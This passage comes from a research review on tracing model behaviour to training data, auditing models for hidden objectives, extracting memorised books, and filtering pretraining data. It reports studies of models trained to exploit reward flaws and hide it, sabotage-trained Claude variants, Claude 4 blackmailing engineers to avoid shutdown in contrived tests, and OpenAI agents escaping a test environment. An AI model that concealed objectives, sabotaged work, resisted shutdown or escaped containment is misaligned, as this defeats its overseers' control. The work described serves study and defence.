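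Memorisation of repeated text is also likely to carry over to large commercial models. Larger Pythia and Hubble models memorised more than smaller ones, and the tendency follows from training a model to predict text it has seen many times. Outsiders can partly test this on a closed product. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word with web search off, it has memorised that passage. Failure to reproduce a passage shows much less, because the company may filter such output or may have trained the model against copying, as Apertus's developers did.

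The case for broad changes to pretraining text is weaker, because it rests largely on Tice and colleagues' four models. Their results make it plausible that a commercial developer could improve its assistant's behaviour by adding text about well-behaved AI, even late in pretraining, since adding it only in the last 10% gave most of the benefit. The size of the improvement would depend on what the company's corpus already contains about AI and what its post-training already teaches, so it can't be predicted from the 25-point improvement in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

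## What can be learned with and without access to the training data

The strongest evidence that training text caused a behaviour comes from changing the text and training the model again. For a production model, only the developer can do this. Everyone else has to use the data, parameters or replies that the developer makes available.

| Position | What is possible | Strongest claim this usually supports |
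|---|---|---|
| Developer with the data, parameters and training code | Searching the text, computing influence from gradients, changing examples and retraining | Changing these examples changes the behaviour |
| Auditor given the data and parameters | Searching the text, computing influence from gradients, testing candidates on small models | These documents are in the corpus and probably contributed |
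| Researcher with open weights only | Measuring probabilities and activations, extracting memorised text, training the model further on new text | The model memorised this passage, or responds in this way to new training |
| Outsider with a paid interface | Asking questions, extracting memorised text from replies, fine-tuning where the company allows it | The model shows this behaviour or can reproduce this passage |

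Developers rarely repeat pretraining for such a test, so even they have better evidence about post-training than about pretraining. Auditors may get much less access than the table assumes. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

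### An audit with and without the data

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the value of access to the training data. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One such flaw was a preference for answers that recommend films. In later stages, they trained the model to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

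Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that the successful teams had access to the parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. With four teams, this is weak statistical evidence that access mattered. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

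The comparison also can't separate the value of the data from that of the parameters. The data probably helped a great deal, because it contained documents that described the flaws in plain language, and finding a few of them was enough to learn much of the answer. Even the team's work on the model's internals relied on the data, since the sparse autoencoder in that audit had been trained on the synthetic documents. An ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain a written explanation of the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

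In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (December 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but replacing reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers. Two ways of making the original model write outside its role as an assistant had revealed the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the replica. A standard sparse autoencoder contained a feature that activated both when the replica exploited a flaw and when it read the synthetic documents. However, no teams audited the replica, so the researchers don't know whether this feature would have led anyone to the objective, and the finding about access still rests on the original four teams.

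The way the model learned its objective may have made it easier to audit. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them without the training data. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. With the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, the agent identified the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents. On the others, the tool's benefit was modest, and it mostly disappeared when the models had been trained more strongly to conceal their behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares seven ways of training the same harmless quirks into a small OLMo 2 model. It also reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can find a quirk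 in the model's internals.

Access to the parameters helped less than good questioning in *AuditBench*. Across all the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best questioning tool. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations.

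Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the task. Seeing one layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies by four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and further layers added little. More queries and a larger analysis model mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. They did not test access to the training data.

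An auditor can sometimes find a behaviour without access to the training data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher examined five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Using reports on about 2,100 test conversations per model, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. An automated auditor working alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. The team had not trained any of the models to hide the sabotage, and the audit did not identify the training examples behind it.

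### Whether the advantage would last at commercial scale

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied unwanted behaviours both with and without access to the training data. Without the data, it used an automated search to find requests that made Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models respond inappropriately. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

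The researchers could trace similar failures to their source only in Tülu 3, whose post-training data are public. They had a language model write short descriptions of each training prompt and answer. For a given failure, they found the 1,000 answer descriptions most similar to the bad response, then counted which features were common in the prompts paired with those answers. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a question used formal words. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses were in one coding dataset.

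They confirmed one of these explanations by retraining. Tülu 3 sometimes denied true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions that credited an invention to the wrong person, with answers correcting the mistake. Training with fewer of these examples, or adding similar questions that credited the right person, made the model deny true facts less often, and it still rejected over 90% of the false claims. The same cause might explain Haiku's answer about 5 + 8, but an outsider cannot run this experiment on Haiku.

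This advantage should last for post-training data, which are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Tülu 3's main set has about 940,000 examples. OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion training documents, so describing each one with a language model would take about 3,400 times as many descriptions as Tülu 3's set. An exact search of that much text takes seconds, but the auditor must already know which words to look for.

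Broad behaviours are harder to trace, even with all the data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of several attribution methods on behaviours learned from example answers, in which removing the examples the methods selected often worked worse than removing random ones. Goodfire had more success with a narrower behaviour in OLMo 2, complying with certain harmful requests that the model had previously refused. Retraining without the flagged comparisons significantly reduced this compliance. An auditor of a commercial model would therefore probably benefit most from the data when a behaviour is specific and comes from post-training.

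### What developers have traced in their own models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how its production models came to mention goblins and other creatures too often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later analysis found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

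OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. As the use of these words increased under that personality, it increased by nearly the same proportion without the personality. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also contained many examples with these words. OpenAI believes that the reward encouraged the use of these words and that reusing the models' own answers as training data helped it spread.

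An auditor who had only the fine-tuning data could have found the goblins, but not the reward that favoured them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid mentioning such creatures. OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, but its account does not report a stronger test, which would compare two models that differed only in this reward or in the reused answers.

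Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, in contrived tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training had encouraged it, or the safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible, because most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without the tools an agent uses.

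They tested this mainly by adding training data. Documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

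These results show that the added text can improve the behaviour, which is useful to a developer. They are weaker evidence about the original cause, since stories about good AI might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. The researchers think the model probably learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour, but they did not trace it to particular stories or retrain a model without them. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini tested the cause more directly, because the team replaced the suspected example answers with others and retrained.

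Developers can also examine a model's internals to study its behavior without identifying the training data responsible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the model's activations represented Russian before the message gave any direct sign that its writer spoke it. This helps explain the reply but doesn't identify which examples taught the model to guess the writer's language. In separate work, Anthropic studied how the values Claude expresses vary between versions, and says its method may eventually help connect these differences to training decisions.

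### Attribution through a substitute model

An outsider who can't compute gradients on a commercial model could train another model on the same data and compute them there. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this on several kinds of model. When the substitute belonged to the same architecture family as the target, its attribution scores approximated the target's well, even if the models differed in size. A substitute from a randomly chosen family failed, even when the researchers also trained it to imitate the target's outputs.

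Untrained models also gave somewhat informative scores. This reduces the computation the method needs, but it also suggests that some of the agreement comes from similarities in the data rather than from anything the target learned. The evidence is also weaker because, as the researchers point out, the linear datamodeling score can't test an attribution for one particular trained model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the full training set. For large language models, this may be a bigger obstacle than guessing the architecture family. Someone who trained a substitute model on public web text would get scores for that text, including documents the commercial model may not have been trained on, but none for any private data in its training set. The method is more practical for a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model, because the customer knows the fine-tuning examples.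 It could help explain what the fine-tuning changed, but not what the model had learned before.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a particular text. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so many tests start from those probabilities. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines several signals based on these probabilities for each part of a document before judging the whole. The method requires access to the probability of every token in any text the auditor submits, which many paid interfaces do not provide.

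A high probability may only mean that the text is easy to predict. For fine-tuning data, the framework therefore also uses the model from before fine-tuning. In its simplest form, such a comparison is

change = log p(text, after) − log p(text, before)

A common phrase has a high probability both before and after further training, so the change is small. A large increase in probability suggests that the model trained on the text or something close to it. For pretraining data, there is no earlier model to compare against.

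In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) developed a test that needs only the model's replies. They hid words that were hard to guess from the rest of a passage, such as a minor character's name, and asked the model to fill them in. They flagged a passage as memorised if the model recovered at least two of the hidden words. When the hidden words were characters' names in fiction, 82% of the passages flagged for GPT-4 were in the group the researchers treated as memorised, and the test found 75% of that group.

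These figures may overstate how well the test works. The passages treated as memorised came from popular books, while the unseen ones came from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The two groups therefore differ in age and fame as well as in whether the model could have been trained on them. A model could also learn a famous character's name from reviews or plot summaries without being trained on the book. A fairer test would compare similar texts of the same age, some used in training and some not, but outsiders seldom know which texts a company used.

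The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the texts are memorised, which was about half in this test. The published figures imply false alarms on about 16% of the unseen passages. Suppose an author checks 1,000 passages, of which the model has memorised 50. At the same rates, the test would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag about 154, so only about one flag in five would be right.

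The test worked less well on news articles. The sample was 100 New York Times articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and 100 later CNN articles. For GPT-4, the most precise version of the test was right about 70% of the articles it flagged, but it flagged only 14% of the lawsuit articles. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw an article. Even a reliable positive result would only show that the article was in the training data, not that it affected any particular answer.

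### Extracting memorised passages

Reproducing a long passage is stronger evidence than a membership test. Besides checking whether an open-weight model continues a passage correctly, as in the Pythia experiments, researchers can calculate the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each token in a 50-token continuation had a probability of 0.5, a model would produce the exact continuation about once in a million billion attempts. Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which Llama 1 13B assigns the correct continuation a probability of 0.143. For 50 tokens, that probability would mean an average of about 0.96 per token.

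The usual test would have missed this case because it takes only the most likely token at each step, and the resulting text differed from the book in its final punctuation mark. Together, the exact text and two near-copies had a probability of 0.358, which is 2.5 times that of the exact text alone. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of all close matches, and find much more memorisation. The method requires token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models better than commercial ones.

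Researchers can still recover long texts from some commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four models, which ran between mid-August and mid-September 2025 according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word*. Counting near-exact matches, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They did not need to bypass safeguards to get text from two of the four models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

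Results like these leave little doubt that a model memorised the text. They do not identify the copy it learned from, since a popular book may appear in many places online. They also don't show how much the book contributed to the model's other writing. GPT-4.1 may have memorised the book despite its refusal. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 OpenAI's models no longer reproduced the newspaper articles word for word, as they had in the lawsuit's examples, and suggest further training or output filters as the likely reason.

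### What disclosure laws make public

The EU's AI Act requires providers to publish summaries of their training data, but these leave out the individual documents that attribution methods score. Under the European Commission's template, providers list broad categories and amounts of data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds and approximate number of data points, and whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material.

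A domain name doesn't show which of a site's pages a company kept after filtering, how often the model was trained on them, or how many other pages contained the same information. A summary may help an author decide which company to question, or an auditor decide which datasets to request.

The amount of text on a subject is also a poor measure of its effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) searches the weights of a fine-tuned OLMo model for directions that correspond to particular subjects, then compares them with samples of the model's post-training data. The method found no directions for politics, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples, but found three for Midjourney, an image generator, which made up only about 0.1%. Mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7%, yet the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test, compared with 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama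 3 model. The method may have missed some effects, but someone who had only the percentages would have expected politics to have a much clearer effect than Midjourney.

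## A worked case: removing a subject from the training data

A developer that does not want its model to learn about a subject can remove the text about it before pretraining. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. The developer may then claim that the finished model cannot help with that subject.

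Testing this claim requires two models that differ only in the filter:

effect of the filter = f(D, then Q) − f(D without F, then Q)

Here f is the score on questions about the subject, D is the full pretraining text, F is the text the filter removes, and Q is the post-training data. To support the claim, the effect must be positive and the filtered model must score close to chance. If it scores higher, the reason may be hard to find, because every filter misses some relevant documents and the model may also have worked out answers from related text.

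"Ability" also needs a definition, because a model that can't answer from memory may still answer well when a relevant paper is in its prompt, or after a little more training on the subject.

### Removing medicine from small models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small learn too little about dangerous subjects for a test to detect a loss of ability, so the researchers instead removed medical content from the training data and tried to preserve the models' ability in biology.

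The researchers compared three filters. The first dropped whole documents about medicine. The second let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The third and strictest also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. An article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can target only the medical tokens. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

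To compare sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing the filter had in effect wasted:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for the document filter and over 7,000-fold for the strictest token filter. If parameters and training tokens shrink by the same factor, a 7,000-fold cut in compute reduces each by a factor of about 84. The model trained with the strictest token filter therefore predicted medical papers roughly as well as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters.

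The slowdown grew with model size for every filter. That increase is better supported than the figure of 7,000. By the same rule, the smallest model used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, so the researchers seem to have reached 7,000 by extending the unfiltered models' trend below the sizes they trained.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. After training as chatbots, the token-filtered models gave far worse answers to health questions, including the statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

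Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the strictest filter refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that refusal is easy to learn when it only requires separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

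Two results are less encouraging for large models. Relative to their pretraining compute, larger models needed less fine-tuning on medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model. The filter therefore took away more as models grew, but attackers could undo it with a smaller share of the original effort. (Unlearning was weaker still: at 1.8 billion parameters, an unlearned model caught up with a thirteenth of the fine-tuning tokens that the strictest filter required.)

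The filter also became much less effective when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a small extra share of tokens. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. A reversal is a serious possibility because the threshold that Gu and colleagues found is lower for larger models, so they can learn rarer facts.

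### Removing dangerous biology at 6.9 billion parameters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models large enough to test for knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. Both of their filters removed all flagged documents from the main pretraining set, or 8.4% of its documents. In the final 50 billion tokens, the stronger filter again removed all flagged documents, while the weaker one used a classifier to review them and kept nearly half. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing.

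The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused but is not itself secret or harmful. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and they compare the probability it gives each answer.

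On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. The team found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension in the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the subject back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text on that subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier post-training safeguards lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This suggests the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, whereas circuit breaking had only hidden it.

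The fine-tuning set was still only about 0.06% as large as the pretraining text. The researchers concede that someone who can run 10,000 steps could easily run more, but they expect collecting suitable text to be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

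The researchers also tried to go further than filtering by adding false information about the subject late in pretraining. They expected this to make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that any text resembling biology helped the models to guess. When filtered text is replaced with text on a similar subject, the replacement can also affect the test results.

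These results come from one model size and one subject. The models had no instruction training, and the team chose the amount of pretraining so that the unfiltered model would reach 50% on the original questions. The experiment cannot show how a filter would work on a model that starts with far more knowledge.

Durability may also depend on the kind of data. The UK's AI Security Institute tested filters on models that learn from protein sequences, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls them effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The accompanying paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), also discusses Evo 2, a released genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the training data. Fine-tuning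 on the missing genomes improved some of its risky abilities. There is no version of Evo 2 trained without the filter to compare it with, so nobody knows how much of those abilities the filter had removed.

### What commercial developers report

Anthropic ran its own comparison. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained pairs of models from scratch. They describe the models only as medium-sized. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained was

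(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the measured ability. Scores on science, prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The model had little measurable ability to lose, and some of what remained may have come from guessing tricks that O'Brien and colleagues worked to exclude. Even so, the loss was much smaller than the near-total loss in *Deep Ignorance*.

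Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy on labelled examples poorly predicts its effect on the pretrained model. The most accurate classifier on their test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. When they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the pretrained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They used the smaller classifier alone instead, which they probably would not have chosen without the pretraining runs.

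An Anthropic employee has since said publicly that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect, and that a filter broad enough to work would probably also remove much useful biology and chemistry. The employee gave no model sizes or scores. Anthropic has also developed an alternative to filtering, called GRAM, but has not tested it at the scale of its largest models or used it in Claude. The company warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

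Other developers say they filter training data but don't report how well it works. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), describes filtering harmful content from pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from the whole pretraining set, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Neither account compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers' documentation often omits even the amount of data filtered, and it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

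Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight Inkling models in 2026, is interested in filtering because much of biology consists of specific findings that a model has to learn from its training data. But the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls filtering "an active research question rather than an established solution", partly because a capable model might deduce what the filter removed.

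### Removing or adding text about badly behaved AI

Developers could also try filtering to change what a model tends to do. Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI misbehaviour makes models misbehave. Their filter removed 9.3% of pretraining documents, a similar share to the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but the effect was much less complete. Before post-training, the filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the scenarios that the invented documents covered. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked far better.

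A model choosing at random between the two actions would pick the misaligned one half the time, so neither the 45% for the model trained on ordinary text nor the 51% for the one shown text about badly behaved AI indicates a preference for misbehaviour. The filter had a larger effect, but it removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so Tice and colleagues cannot attribute the improvement specifically to removing stories about misbehaviour.

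After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, but some ways of adding such documents only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in misalignment. The benefit of training on documents about well-behaved AI persisted through post-training and later harmless fine-tuning, but this training did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

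The side effects were modest. After post-training, average accuracy on seven tests of general ability was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% to 47% for the models trained on text about well-behaved AI. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The unfiltered model also shares its main pretraining run with the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, so any peculiarity of that run would affect both studies.

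O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removal works better for knowledge because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so the model has no other source for them once those documents are removed. A tendency such as rudeness does not require precise information, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This fits other experiments in which filtering out toxic text made models less robust to some attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by filtering a fact and a tendency of equal frequency from the same corpus.

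| Study | Largest size tested | Trend with size | Post-training included | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford (medicine) | 1.8 billion | Filter removes more; relatively less fine-tuning restores it | Yes, chat and refusal training | Yes: slight loss in biology |
| O'Brien and colleagues (dangerous biology) | 6.9 billion | Not tested | No instruction training; circuit breaking tested | Yes: none found |
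| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (weapons) | Undisclosed, "medium" | Not reported | Not reported | Yes: no significant loss |
| Tice and colleagues (AI behaviour) | 6.9 billion | Not tested | Yes, but no reinforcement learning | Yes: 1 point for filtering, 2 to 4 for added text |

### How far the claims apply to a production model

If a company removed nearly all text about a narrow factual subject, its model would probably know less about that subject from memory. All three language-model experiments on knowledge support this, and in the one that tested several model sizes, the effect grew with size. The amount of knowledge the model would lose is uncertain, since the measured loss ranged from a third of the ability to almost all of it.

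The stronger claim, that the finished model lacks the ability, is not justified. Many commercial assistants can search the web, which puts them in the same position as the filtered models that answered well with an abstract in the prompt. The company would need another safeguard to stop an assistant from using what it finds. Post-training could also return some of the knowledge, particularly if the example answers come from a teacher model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, has warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution and expects even aggressive filters to stop working as models become more capable.

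The cheapest useful experiment on this claim would need no new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could give both the same modern post-training, including general answers from a larger teacher model and reinforcement learning, and then repeat the questions without supplying any documents. In the study by Tice and colleagues, training on example answers took about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining. If the gap between the two models' scores closed, a company could no longer rely on a pretraining filter alone, even for knowledge recalled from memory. If the gap remained, the main doubt about recall would be whether the result holds for larger models. A developer could investigate that by adding documents about invented subjects to a large training run it already planned, varying the number per subject to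 see how few the model needs. The Hubble researchers inserted texts this way without harming general ability.

For dispositions, the evidence suggests that text about AI in a commercial model's pretraining data probably has some influence on how the model behaves as an assistant. The evidence is mixed on whether stories about misbehaving AI make the finished assistant behave worse, since the direction of the effect may depend on when in pretraining the stories appear and how many there are.

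A larger test of this would also take fairly little computing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. Researchers could therefore continue training copies of the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a billion tokens each. Some copies would train on documents about well-behaved AI, some on documents about badly behaved AI and some on documents about neither, with several random seeds for each. All would then get the same post-training. Up to the end of training on example answers, each copy would need about 4% of the computing that Tice and colleagues used to pretrain one model. If the copies trained on documents about badly behaved AI were consistently worse after post-training,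 the claim would become much more credible for commercial assistants.
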